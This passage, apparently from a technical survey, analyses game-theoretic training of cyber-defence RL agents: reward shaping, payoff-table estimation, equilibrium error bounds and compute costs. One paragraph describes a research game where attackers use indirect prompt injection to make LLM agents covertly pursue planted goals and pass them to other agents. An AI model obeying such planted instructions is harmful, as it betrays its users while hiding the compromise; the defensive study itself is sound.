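Palmer and colleagues' potential doesn't need any of this. The old critics and the mixture stay fixed while a response trains. If the averages and standard deviations in $Z$ stay fixed too, $\Phi$ changes only between rounds.

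The defender observes the network only partially, so its critics rate alerts rather than the network's true state. The cancellation still holds in this case. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of visited states, and the same algebra works for a history of observations. The algebra requires only that the potential has one value per time step, a starting value that the policy can't affect, and a final value of zero.

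It is harder to ensure that the potential is a good one. Suppose an attacker has compromised a machine without raising an alert, so the critic rates the network as clean. When the defender uses Analyse and discovers the intrusion, the potential drops from 0 to −4 and the learner receives −3.6 for looking. This penalty balances out once the defender repairs the machine, but early in training it could discourage the defender from looking at all. Since training takes place in a simulator, one remedy would be to compute the potential from the true state, which the defender itself never needs to see.

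### Shaping in CAGE Challenges 2 and 4

Palmer and colleagues tested shaping near the end of a CAGE 2 run, after 22 rounds, when the restricted value was a loss of about 30 points per 100-step episode. One defender method came from Cardiff University's winning entry, with its fingerprinting switched off. The other was a PPO from the company Cybermonic that represents the network as a graph so that the policy can use the connections between machines. The attacker was a PPO agent that could choose only valid actions.

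A second way to reuse earlier work was to start training from an existing network's weights. The shorter runs started from a "generalist" policy and lasted 1.5 million steps, while the full runs started from random weights and lasted 5 million. The table gives average losses with standard errors. Lower losses are better for the defender and higher losses are better for the attacker. The shaped runs use the weighted set of critics with $\tau = 1$.

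| Policy being trained | Starting weights | Runs per setting | Loss without shaping | Loss with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based defender | Generalist | 10 | 38.3 ± 2.7 | 29.8 ± 1.2 |
| Graph-based defender | Random | 1 | 29.5 ± 1.7 | 27.8 ± 1.5 |
| Cardiff defender | Random | 1 | 31.2 ± 2.3 | 30.3 ± 1.5 |
| Attacker | Generalist | 10 | 24.2 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 0.4 |
| Attacker | Random | 1 | 28.6 ± 0.4 | 29.5 ± 0.8 |

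In the short runs, shaping cut the defender's average loss by 8.5 points, a statistically significant difference. This only brought the new defender level with the existing mixture; without shaping, it did much worse than the mixture. Shaping had no significant effect on the attacker in the short runs. Results were slightly better with shaping in all the full runs, but this is weak evidence because each setting was run only once and the differences were only one or two points.

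Using one old critic at a time gave average losses between 29.4 and 34.0. The best and worst of these results came from critics whose policies had the same probability in the mixture, 0.3, so a policy's probability is a poor predictor of how useful its critic is. The combined potential did nearly as well as the best single critic, and the analyst did not need to know which critic that was.

The starting weights mattered more for the attacker than shaping did. Attackers that began from the generalist inflicted about 24 or 25 points, compared with about 29 for those that began from random weights and trained for longer. Earlier in the same run, starting from old weights had made the search appear finished when it wasn't. After about 20 rounds of short runs, neither side could find a notable improvement on a loss of 27.30, but a fresh attacker trained for 5 million steps raised the loss to 93.05.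 Once that attacker was added to the table, the defender's new mixture brought the loss back to 29.75. The fresh attacker had both new weights and more training, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But reusing old weights carries no guarantee like the one for shaping, because nothing cancels their influence if training fails to move far enough from the old policy.

The theorem doesn't exactly cover these runs either. Palmer and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.99 in training but used $\gamma = 1$ inside the shaping term. They had found that with 0.99 in both places, a small improvement often earned a penalty. A move from a potential of 2.00 to 2.01, for instance, gives $0.99 \times 2.01 - 2.00 = -0.01$. With the mismatch, the shaping total becomes

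$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. The last two terms are a weighted average of the potentials after the start, so training slightly favours policies that keep the network in states the old critics liked. The distortion can't exceed the range of $\Phi$, which is probably a few points given the normalisation. That is small, but so are most of the differences in the table.

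In CAGE 4, Palmer and colleagues used their multiple response oracles to train each side both with and without shaping, as two separate methods. This is a sensible precaution, because if the potential is misleading, the side wastes some computing time but still has the response trained without shaping. In the first round, the shaped defenders lost fewer points than the unshaped ones (368.76 against 378.27), but the shaped attackers did less damage than the unshaped ones (484.31 against 492.33). With one run each, neither difference is strong evidence about shaping. Both sets of experiments also compare final scores at equal budgets, so they don't measure how many training steps shaping saves.

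### Hand-made dense rewards

Most cyber simulators instead deal with delayed penalties by using a dense reward, which includes frequent small penalties. The CAGE 2 reward is one example. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether dense rewards produce good defenders.

They compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which are given only in a few situations. They ran PPO in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, with 2 to 50 machines in a line, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, against the B-line attacker. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive reward is +1 when no machine is compromised, and the sparse negative reward is −1 when all of them are. In MiniCAGE, the positive reward is given when the attacker is confined to the user subnet and no machines are compromised, and the negative reward is given for an Impact.

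Agents trained on different rewards can't be compared by those rewards, so Bates and colleagues scored them all by the number of compromised machines. They counted these machines in the middle and at the end of each time step and used the higher count, because a defender can repair a machine before the simulator calculates the reward. They ran training 25 times for each setting and tested each final policy over 1,000 episodes.

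| Training reward | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE | Worst 5% of episodes, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Simulator's dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The sparse positive reward did well because episodes begin with a nearly clean network, so the learner receives the reward early and often. The sparse negative reward did badly, and Bates and colleagues point out that its signal disappears as the defender improves. In the 50-machine network, with the attacker moving first in each step, all 25 runs with either of the two successful sparse rewards found an optimal policy, while none of the dense runs did.

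The MiniCAGE results only partly support the paper's general conclusion that sparse rewards give better and less risky defenders. The average advantage is only about a tenth of a machine, and the dense reward has the best result in the worst 5% of episodes. The sparse positive defender allowed about 1.6 privilege escalations per episode on enterprise and operational machines, compared with 30, but it allowed 0.28 Impacts, compared with 0.03. Whether that is a better defence depends on how much an Impact matters, which a count of compromised machines leaves out.

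Potential-based shaping wouldn't correct a badly chosen dense reward, because it doesn't change which policy is best under that reward. Palmer and colleagues' game uses the CAGE reward as the payoff, so the best policy would still reflect any flaws in that reward. An analyst could instead make a sparse goal the payoff and use old critics to guide training. Bates and colleagues didn't test potential-based shaping, and they consider it an open question whether a suitable potential can be built when the defender sees only part of the network.

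### Scoring with the original reward

The payoff table has to use the original reward, whatever reward a learner trains on. The shaping terms cancel only in the discounted sum, and the table holds undiscounted totals. In the one-machine example, each fall and repair adds $-3.6 + 4 = 0.4$ to the undiscounted total, so ten such cycles would give a defender 4 extra points in the table from shaping alone.

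Each round also has its own potential, so two identical defenders from different rounds would get different shaped scores, and the linear program would give more weight to the one whose potential produced the higher score. The attacker's shaping uses its own critics, so the two sides' shaped scores would no longer sum to zero, and the minimax argument behind the linear program would fail.

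## Estimating the payoff table

Two fixed policies can produce very different results from one episode to the next, because exploits sometimes fail, alerts are noisy and many policies choose their actions at random. To measure one entry in the payoff table, the analyst therefore runs $n$ episodes with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and computes an average, a standard deviation and a standard error:

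$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - \hat{\ell})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose four episodes lose 12, 31, 18 and 19 points. The average is 20, the standard deviation is 8.0 and the standard error is 4.0. With so few episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33, which is too wide to be useful. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 250 episodes in total.

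Some pairings need far more episodes than others. In the published CAGE 2 results, the confidence interval for loss to B-line over 1,000 episodes was half a point wide for Agent 1 and nearly six points wide for Agent 16. Agent 16's losses evidently vary about eleven times as much between episodes, so measuring them as precisely would take about 130 times as many episodes.

The number of episodes used in practice varies just as widely. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) evaluates its defender against B-line over 12,800 episodes (200 batches of 64), each 1,000 steps long, for what would be a single entry in the payoff table. More realistic settings allow far fewer. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports 134 episodes, about 30 for each type of defender. The attacker's strategy, the presence of simulated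 users and the set of machines on the network all varied at random between episodes, so each combination of conditions had only a handful of episodes.

Even a precise average can hide rare, large losses. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning CAGE entry that lost 8.09 points on average in 100-step episodes against B-line. Since a compromised operational server costs 10 points per step, the paper concludes that on average the server is never compromised. But the average would be the same if the defender lost 100 points in 5% of episodes and about 3 in the rest. An analyst who cares about rare disasters should keep the individual episode losses as well as the table of averages.

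### How the table grows

With $n_D$ defender policies and $n_A$ attacker policies, the table has $n_D n_A$ entries. If each side has $k$ policies and adds one, the analyst has to measure $2k + 1$ new entries, which is 43 when each pool grows from 21 to 22 policies. If the analyst uses several learning methods and adds three policies to each side of a 21-by-21 table, the number of new entries rises to 135.

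Wright's pooled game had 109 attacker and 182 defender strategies, or 19,838 possible pairings. At the 400 episodes per pairing that he used within each run, filling that table from scratch would take about 7.9 million episodes. Depending on the simulator, this may take more compute than training the policies, but either way the analyst has an obvious reason to run fewer episodes or skip some entries. To do either safely, the analyst needs to know how errors in the table affect the equilibrium.

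### The $2\tau$ bound

Let $\ell(b, r)$ be the true expected loss and $\hat{\ell}(b, r) = \ell(b, r) + \Delta(b, r)$ the estimate in the table, and suppose every error $\Delta(b, r)$ is at most $\tau$ in absolute value. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that any equilibrium of the estimated table is a $2\tau$-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that neither side can gain more than $2\tau$ by changing strategy while the other side keeps its own.

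The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mu_B$ and $\mu_R$ be the equilibrium mixtures of the estimated table. If the defender switches from $\mu_B$ to some policy $b$, its true gain is

$$\ell(\mu_B, \mu_R) - \ell(b, \mu_R) = \big[\hat{\ell}(\mu_B, \mu_R) - \hat{\ell}(b, \mu_R)\big] + \Delta(b, \mu_R) - \Delta(\mu_B, \mu_R)$$

The bracket is the gain according to the table. It can't be positive, because $\mu_B$ is already a best response in the table. That leaves

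$$\ell(\mu_B, \mu_R) - \ell(b, \mu_R) \;\le\; \Delta(b, \mu_R) - \Delta(\mu_B, \mu_R) \;\le\; 2\tau$$

since each of the two remaining terms is an average of errors no larger than $\tau$. The same argument works for the attacker. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium, from which a side could still gain $\gamma$ in the estimated table, the bound becomes $2\tau + \gamma$, as *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows.

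In a zero-sum game the result is a little stronger. The $\Delta(\mu_B, \mu_R)$ terms cancel when we add the two sides' gains, so the whole equilibrium gap is at most $2\tau$. The estimated value is also within $\tau$ of the true value.

For example, in the earlier two-by-two game, defender A's true losses are 10 to the direct attacker and 40 to the sweeping one, while B's are 30 and 20. Suppose each estimate is off by 2, giving 12 and 38 for A and 28 and 22 for B. The solver then assigns A a probability of 0.1875 instead of 0.25. The attacker's mixture stays at half and half, and the defender's true expected loss is still 25. The attacker could raise that loss to 26.25 by always attacking directly, but this gain of 1.25 is well below the guaranteed limit of 4.

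"True" here refers to the restricted game, so the bound covers only switches to policies already in the table.

In general-sum games, some quantities cannot be estimated reliably even from an accurate table. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that these games can have several equilibria with different total payoffs, and that small errors can make the worst equilibrium look arbitrarily better or worse than it is. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games because all their equilibria have the same value.

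### How many episodes the bound requires

Tuyls and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent results is likely to stray from its expectation. For a zero-sum table with $M$ entries, $n$ episodes per entry and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability that every entry is within $\tau$ of the truth is at least

$$\big(1 - 2e^{-2n\tau^2}\big)^{M}$$

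A 21-by-21 table has $M = 441$ entries. Estimating every entry to within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence requires about 1,950 episodes per entry, or 860,000 in total. Even then, the guarantee is only that neither player can gain more than a tenth of the payoff range by switching strategies within the table.

That range can be very wide in cyber defence. An attacker can repeat the Impact action, worth 10 points each time, for most of a 100-step CAGE 2 episode. If the range is 900 points, 5% of it is 45 points, which is several times what the best entries lose in an episode.

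The poker example from Tuyls and colleagues has the same problem. They took three policies per side from the first rounds of a PSRO run on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, and estimated each entry from 100 samples. Results can range from −13 to 13. By their inequality, all the errors are below about 4.7 points with 95% confidence, so either player might gain up to 9.4 by switching policies. But the payoffs in the table range only from −6.10 to 1.06, a spread of 7.16, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any gain possible under the table's estimates.

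The actual errors are usually much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the results could be as spread out as their range allows. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) instead uses bounds that depend on the measured variance. One of its algorithms, progressive sampling with pruning, also stops sampling a pairing once there is enough evidence about it. These methods reach the same guarantees with far fewer samples, but they are still designed to estimate the whole table accurately, including pairings that neither side would play.

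### Weighting errors by the equilibrium

In September 2026, Lanier and colleagues sharpened the bound by keeping information that the last step of the proof throws away. The error term for a defender policy $b$ is a weighted average:

$$\Delta(b, \mu_R) = \sum_{r} \mu_R(r)\,\Delta(b, r)$$

If the attacker's equilibrium mixture gives a policy probability 0.9, an error of 5 points in that policy's column contributes 4.5 to the sum. At probability 0.1 it contributes 0.5, and at zero it contributes nothing. Replacing the largest error in the table with the largest weighted error gives

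$$\text{defender's gain} \;\le\; 2\max_{b}\sum_{r}\mu_R(r)\,|\Delta(b, r)| \;\le\; 2\tau$$

and the attacker's bound weights errors by the defender's mixture in the same way.

The direction of the errors matters too. The defender can have a profitable switch only if the table overstates the loss of an alternative or understates the loss of the current mixture. Errors the other way make the current mixture look worse than it is, which is harmless for this purpose. The tightest version of the bound therefore keeps the signs:

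$$\text{defender's gain} \;\le\; \max_{b}\Delta(b, \mu_R) - \Delta(\mu_B, \mu_R)$$

Lanier and colleagues checked these bounds in 240 runs on games small enough to know the true payoffs. The signed bound averaged a quarter of the standard one, and it held in every run once they added the solver's own small error. It helps explain why a partly wrong table can still produce a good equilibrium, but computing it requires the true payoffs, which an analyst with a network simulator doesn't have. The paper's closing claim that its tighter bounds don't require access to the true payoffs is therefore wrong for the signed bound.

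### Which entries matter

The policies with nonzero probability in a mixture are its support. To check whether the defender could gain by switching, the analyst needs every defender's loss against each attacker in the attacker's support. The corresponding check for the attacker needs every attacker's result against each defender in the defender's support. If the supports contain $s_D$ and $s_A$ policies, these checks use $n_D s_A$ and $n_A s_D$ entries. They share $s_D s_A$ entries, so the total is

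$$B^* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

Every other entry pairs a defender outside the support with an attacker outside the support. An error in one of these entries, however large, does not affect either side's gain.

| Policies per side | Support per side | Calculation | Entries needed | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 42 + 42 − 4 | 80 of 441 | 18% |
| 21 | 12 | 252 + 252 − 144 | 360 of 441 | 82% |

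The saving therefore depends on how many policies the equilibrium uses, and rock-paper-scissors offers none.

The supports determine which entries the analyst needs to simulate, but finding the supports requires a complete table. Lanier and colleagues therefore start with predictions for the missing entries. The analyst solves the table, simulates any unmeasured entries that the resulting supports require, and solves it again. The new equilibrium may use different policies, so the analyst repeats these steps until every required entry comes from simulation. This takes at most $n_D + n_A$ rounds and never simulates more entries than the full table contains.

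The predictions still influence which equilibrium the solver finds, but once the process stops, bad predictions can't hide a profitable switch to another policy in the table. The measured entries still contain sampling error.

### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

A fixed simulation budget may run out before the analyst has covered all $B^*$ entries. Lanier and colleagues propose Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS) for this case. Within each round of PSRO, RWPS simulates the entries most likely to change the equilibrium and predicts the rest.

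1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers. For a neural network, this can be a summary of its outputs in 32 fixed test situations. The simplest alternative is a tag that only identifies the policy.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict an entry from the descriptions of its two policies. Each trains on a different random resample of the entries measured so far. Their average prediction fills the missing entry, and their disagreement $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$ shows how uncertain it is.
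3. Solve 32 random variants of the table. Each uses 80% of the policies on each side and draws the unmeasured entries at random around their predictions.
4. Average each side's mixtures over the 32 solutions, then blend in a small equal weight for every policy. If the results are $\tilde{p}_i$ for defender $i$ and $\tilde{q}_j$ for attacker $j$, the entry's score is $\tilde{p}_i\,\tilde{q}_j\,\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$.
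5. Simulate the unmeasured entry with the highest score. With probability 15%, simulate a randomly chosen entry instead.
6. Retrain the networks after each third of the budget, and solve the completed table at the end.

Every simulated entry stays available in later PSRO rounds, both as a measurement and as training data. Until there are eight simulated entries, a simpler model replaces the networks and predicts payoffs from the general level of each row and column.

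The score depends on both an entry's weights and its uncertainty. An entry with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.012. An entry that is five times as uncertain but whose weights are both 0.02 scores only 0.0002, because learning its value would probably change nothing. The equal weight in step 4 makes up a quarter of the total, so in a pool of 21, even a policy that none of the 32 solutions uses keeps a weight of about 0.012, and RWPS can still choose to test it.

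The random checks guard against missing a dangerous policy that resembles a weak one. Two attackers might behave identically in the 32 test situations and very differently elsewhere. If RWPS has measured one and found it weak, it will predict that the other is weak too and may never simulate it. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule relying only on the descriptions and past measurements can miss a dangerous policy in this way. Changing the share of random checks between zero and 30% made little difference in their ordinary test games, which is unsurprising since none contained such a pair. Covering all $B^*$ entries also removes the danger, because it tests every attacker against every defender in the mixture. RWPS doesn't do this automatically, because its score ranks entries higher when both policies are in use.

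### Results on synthetic games

Lanier and colleagues first tested RWPS on two games whose true equilibrium they could calculate. In the first, each policy has a hidden quality, and payoffs depend on the product of the two sides' qualities. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each side divides five soldiers among three battlefields worth different amounts to each player. Each side can divide its soldiers in 21 ways, so the payoff table has 441 entries. The first game's table is the same size.

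Each measurement averaged four simulated episodes with noise equal to a tenth of the payoff range. PSRO ran for twelve iterations while the pools grew from 3 to 14 policies per side, and the experiment used sixteen random seeds. RWPS could simulate 5% of the table in each iteration. Over the whole run it used 256 episodes, about a third of the 784 needed to simulate every entry, so it saved about two thirds of the episodes rather than 95%.

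The results below are averages and standard deviations of final exploitability (the larger of the two sides' gains) as a fraction of the payoff range. Lower exploitability is better.

| How the table was filled | Episodes | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 ± 0.017 | 0.082 ± 0.042 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 ± 0.099 | 0.222 ± 0.114 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 ± 0.111 | 0.276 ± 0.133 |
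| Random choice, one flat value for missing entries | 256 | 0.113 ± 0.097 | 0.293 ± 0.140 |
| Full simulation | 784 | 0.036 ± 0.023 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |

Minimum-regret-first search concentrates on pairs of policies that look stable and checks the possible switches away from them. Information-gain search picks the pair expected to reveal the most about which pairs are stable. RWPS beat both, though the comparison puts information-gain search at a disadvantage because it is designed to resample pairs it has already visited.

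In the hidden-quality game, RWPS had a lower average than full simulation and beat it on 13 of 16 seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.057$). On Colonel Blotto, full simulation was clearly better ($p = 0.004$). The number of entries each game needs predicts this split, since the hidden-quality game has supports of 2 and needs 80 entries, while Blotto has supports of 12 and needs 360.

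Predicting entries can match measuring them because four noisy episodes give a poor estimate, while a good model pools information from the whole table. The hidden-quality game is ideal for prediction because its payoffs follow exactly the row-and-column pattern that the simpler model assumes, and the policy descriptions contain the hidden quality itself. When Lanier and colleagues replaced those descriptions with random numbers and ran five seeds, RWPS scored 0.060 and minimum-regret-first search 0.053, a difference well within the noise.

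Predictions account for about 62% of the total improvement in both games. When entries were chosen at random, replacing the flat value with predictions cut exploitability from 0.113 to 0.058 in the hidden-quality game and from 0.293 to 0.162 in Blotto. Choosing entries by score then reduced it to 0.024 and 0.082.

Progressive sampling did worst, finishing at 0.223 and 0.627, because the budget was far too small for it. One published schedule starts with 294 samples per entry, but a 5% budget on a 14-by-14 table covers only about ten entries at four episodes each. In a separate test with 100 times the episodes of a full table, two of the three progressive methods matched RWPS.

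### The price of a guarantee

Lanier and colleagues also give a bound that an analyst can compute without knowing the true payoffs. It assumes every unmeasured switch would earn the maximum payoff and adds a margin for sampling error. The bound holds if the analyst has simulated every pairing of policies in the two supports.

Simulating the $B^*$ entries with four episodes each gave upper bounds on exploitability of about 0.94 in the hidden-quality game and 0.52 in Blotto. The equilibria's actual exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. The bounds held in all 48 runs, but the one for the hidden-quality game is of little use because it only rules out gains above 94% of the payoff range.

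More episodes per entry would tighten the bound. With 80 entries, a bound of 0.25 needs 16 episodes per entry, or 1,280 in total, which is fewer than the 1,764 needed for a full table at four episodes per entry. A bound of 0.05 needs 408 per entry, or 32,640 in total, about 18 times as many as that full table. Proving that an equilibrium is good can therefore take far more episodes than finding it.

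### CyGym and the Agentic Network Security Game

The cyber-defence tests are much smaller. In CyGym, the simulator from Lanier and Vorobeychik, Lanier and colleagues used a pool of six policies per side. Every method started with a five-by-five block of measured entries, which left 11 of the 36 entries to measure. In 16 seeds, RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after the first new measurement, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. A version of RWPS that chose entries at random did about as well as the full method, so the advantage here came mainly from prediction.

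They also introduced the Agentic Network Security Game, which extends CyGym to networks of agents built on large language models. These agents read content and call software tools to complete tasks. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read (indirect prompt injection), and the agent then pursues the attacker's goal alongside its legitimate task. Because the task still gets done, the compromise may leave little trace. The attacker can instead redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but blocks the legitimate output and is easier to detect. A compromised agent can pass the instructions on to other agents through its output.

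The defender can audit an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it (which erases its accumulated context), or cut it off from the network. Audits return noisy signals, which are stronger when the planted goal is more valuable. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to learn which ones it still controls. The game is general-sum, since the attacker gains the value of the goals it plants while the defender loses the value of the corrupted work.

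This test used seven policies per side, with a six-by-six block already measured and 13 entries left to measure. RWPS again reached its lowest exploitability after one new measurement. The version that chose entries at random needed four, so the score helped more here than in CyGym. But Lanier and colleagues had to replace the neural networks with the simpler row-and-column model throughout, because the networks predicted the 13 missing entries worse than a flat average did.

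Both experiments add just one policy per side to a small, otherwise complete table, and they measure exploitability only within that table. They don't show whether the advantage lasts over many rounds of PSRO in a cyber simulator. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, again with six policies per side, RWPS performed about as well as the other methods that could run enough simulations to estimate entries. The payoffs differed by less than the simulation noise, so it hardly mattered which entries a method estimated.

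## What the whole analysis costs

Skipping entries in the payoff table reduces the computation needed to fill it, but that matters only if the table accounts for a large share of the total. Most of the remaining computation goes to training, and an analyst can count both in simulator steps.

### Counting simulator steps

Suppose the loop runs for $N$ rounds with $J$ defender methods and $K$ attacker methods, and every training run lasts $S$ steps. Training takes

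$$C_{\text{train}} = N(J + K)\,S$$

If each side starts with one policy and keeps every response, the final table has $(1 + NJ)(1 + NK)$ entries. With $n$ episodes of $T$ steps per entry, filling it takes

$$C_{\text{table}} = (1 + NJ)(1 + NK)\,n\,T$$

Old policies stay fixed, so the analyst simulates each table entry only once. The formula leaves out the brief test of each new policy against the opponent's mixture. It also leaves out the time needed to solve the table, which Lanier and colleagues put at milliseconds.

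The example below is illustrative. It assumes ten rounds, 5 million steps per training run, and 100 episodes of 100 steps per entry.

| | One method per side | Three methods per side |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 20 | 60 |
| Training steps | 100 million | 300 million |
| Table entries | 121 | 961 |
| Steps to fill the table | 1.21 million | 9.61 million |
| Table's share of all steps | 1.2% | 3.1% |

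Tripling the number of methods triples the training but makes the table almost eight times as large. Adding rounds also increases the table faster than the training. With one method per side, going from 10 rounds to 100 multiplies the training steps by 10, to a billion, and the steps needed to fill the table by about 84, to 102 million.

The two costs are equal when the number of episodes per entry is

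$$n^* = \frac{N(J+K)\,S}{(1+NJ)(1+NK)\,T}$$

This is about 8,300 episodes with one method per side and about 3,100 with three. With fewer episodes, savings on the payoff table hardly affect the total. In the three-method case, simulating only a third of the entries would save 6.4 million of 310 million steps, or 2%. Keeping just one response per side in each round would save less than 3%, too little to justify discarding policies that might be useful later.

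### Two claims about the bottleneck

Palmer and colleagues call learning the responses "a computationally expensive endeavour" and blame it for the method's long running times. Lanier and colleagues say the bottleneck is payoff estimation. They argue that computing a best response takes a training run of limited length, while the number of entries in the payoff matrix grows quadratically.

The growth argument is correct, but it doesn't establish when the table overtakes training. With one method per side and the example's other settings, that takes about 1,000 rounds, whereas the longest of Wright's attack-graph runs reached 82.

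Published settings also support Palmer and colleagues' view. Their CAGE 2 run used two defender methods and one attacker method, trained each response for 1.5 million steps, and ran 100 episodes for each table entry. If all three methods trained in each of the first 20 rounds and every policy stayed in the table, training took 90 million steps and filling the table took 8.6 million. Wright's training runs were shorter and he used 400 episodes per entry, but his episodes lasted only ten steps. Filling a table with 35 attackers and 89 defenders, the most he had of each in any single run on the larger graph, takes about 12 million steps. Training 39 of those defenders, with an attacker training alongside each, takes about 66 million.

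Estimating payoffs takes more computation than training when each entry needs many episodes, and noisy pairings can need thousands. The confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues published for CAGE 2 imply that measuring Agent 1's average loss to B-line with a standard error of half a point takes about 65 episodes, while Agent 16 needs about 8,600. A table full of pairings as noisy as Agent 16's would take more computation than the training in either column of the example. Long episodes have the same effect. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* used 1,000-step episodes and spent 12.8 million steps evaluating what would be one entry, which is more than two of the example's training runs.

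Payoff estimation also makes up a larger share of the total work when best responses are easy to compute. A response that starts from an old policy may need a fraction of the usual training, and in a small game the analyst can find the best response by checking a list. Lanier and colleagues' synthetic games have only 21 strategies per side, and their comparisons count best-response episodes separately. Their results therefore show how much selective sampling reduces the work of payoff estimation, but not how much it reduces the work of a complete analysis.

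Counting steps also leaves out some differences in time. A training step takes longer than an evaluation step because it also updates the neural networks. Filling in the table is also easier to speed up, because separate machines can simulate separate entries, while each round of training can't start until the previous one finishes.

Palmer and colleagues report that a round with 5 million steps per response took about a day in CAGE 2. If the two sides trained at the same time, each ran at about 58 steps per second. At that speed, a single machine would fill the 121-entry table in about six hours, compared with ten days for the ten rounds of training. A step count from one study is a poor guide to the running time of another, because speeds vary widely. Wright's rounds, for example, took 21 to 32 hours with no more than a million training steps per side.

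### How many rounds the loop needs

The formula requires the number of rounds, which nobody knows in advance. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* shows that this number can be exponentially large, even with exact best responses.

In the paper's main example, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n - 1$, and the higher number wins. The winner scores 1 point, or 2 if the numbers differ by one, and the loser loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n - 1$.

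Suppose both players start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins by exactly one and scores 2, while any higher number scores only 1. Each player adds the number 1 to their set of strategies, and both play it in the new equilibrium of the restricted game. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on up to $n - 1$. Each side can gain 2 points in every round before the last, so the equilibrium gap stays at 4 during those rounds and doesn't show any progress.

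Even a simple game can have a long list of numbers, because the players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With 20 digits, the game lasts 20 steps and offers two actions at each step, yet double oracle needs over a million rounds. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, because the expected number of rounds still roughly doubles with each extra digit.

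The example also shows that a run can be long even when the equilibrium is simple, with one policy per side, because best responses approach it one number at a time. Every best response in this game is unique, so a better tie-breaking rule wouldn't shorten the run. The paper proves similar bounds for games where the equilibrium is simple and both players see the full state, but only by assuming that ties break in the least helpful way.

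An approximate equilibrium can take far fewer rounds to find than an exact one. In another of the paper's games, one player picks a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. Finding the exact equilibrium takes exponentially many rounds because the players must mix over all $2^k$ strings. But after $2t$ rounds, neither player can gain more than about $1/t$ by switching strategy. After 200 rounds, that limit is about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, however long the string is.

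Some variants of double oracle avoid the exponential worst case. Sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle finish in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. This guarantee helps little in CAGE 2, because the tree grows exponentially with episode length, and the defender alone has 145 actions at each step.

It is unknown whether CAGE 2 has a long sequence of best responses like the number game's. *Exponential Lower Bounds* reports that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list their states. The cyber studies are at the low end of that range. Nine of Wright's ten runs stopped after 21 to 70 rounds. Palmer and colleagues ran about 20 rounds of short training in CAGE 2 and five in CAGE 4 before switching to longer training runs. These rounds were counted only until the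 learners stopped finding improvements or the analysts changed the settings, so an exact double oracle might need more.

### Training in parallel

The training runs within a round are independent, so they can run in parallel. With enough machines, the three-method example takes no longer than the one-method example, because each needs ten training runs in sequence, but it still uses three times as much computation. Training in parallel doesn't reduce accuracy, because every learner still trains against the same frozen mixture.

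Pipeline PSRO, which McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also overlaps the rounds by training several policies for the same side at once, arranged in levels. The lowest level trains against the mixture of finished opponents. Each higher level trains against a mixture that also includes the opposing side's unfinished policies from the levels below. When the lowest policy stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and adds it to the table. The other policies move down a level, and a new one starts at the top. By the time a policy reaches the lowest level, it has already done much of its training.

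However, policies on the higher levels train against opponents that are still changing, so some of their experience may be useless or may teach a response to behaviour that the finished opponent no longer shows. The last stage of a policy's training corrects some of this, because the policy is then on the lowest level and faces only frozen opponents. Pipeline PSRO therefore shortens the wait between finished policies without necessarily reducing the total number of training steps. It has worked on Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego, but using it with a cyber simulator would also require enough memory to run several learners at once.

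### Starting from old policies and stopping early

Shorter training runs directly reduce the largest term in the formula. In CAGE 2, agents that started from scratch often improved significantly after 2.5 million steps, so Palmer and colleagues couldn't just stop the runs sooner. Instead, they started from existing policies and cut each run from 5 million steps to 1.5 million. At the same speed, 20 rounds would take about six days instead of 20 days.

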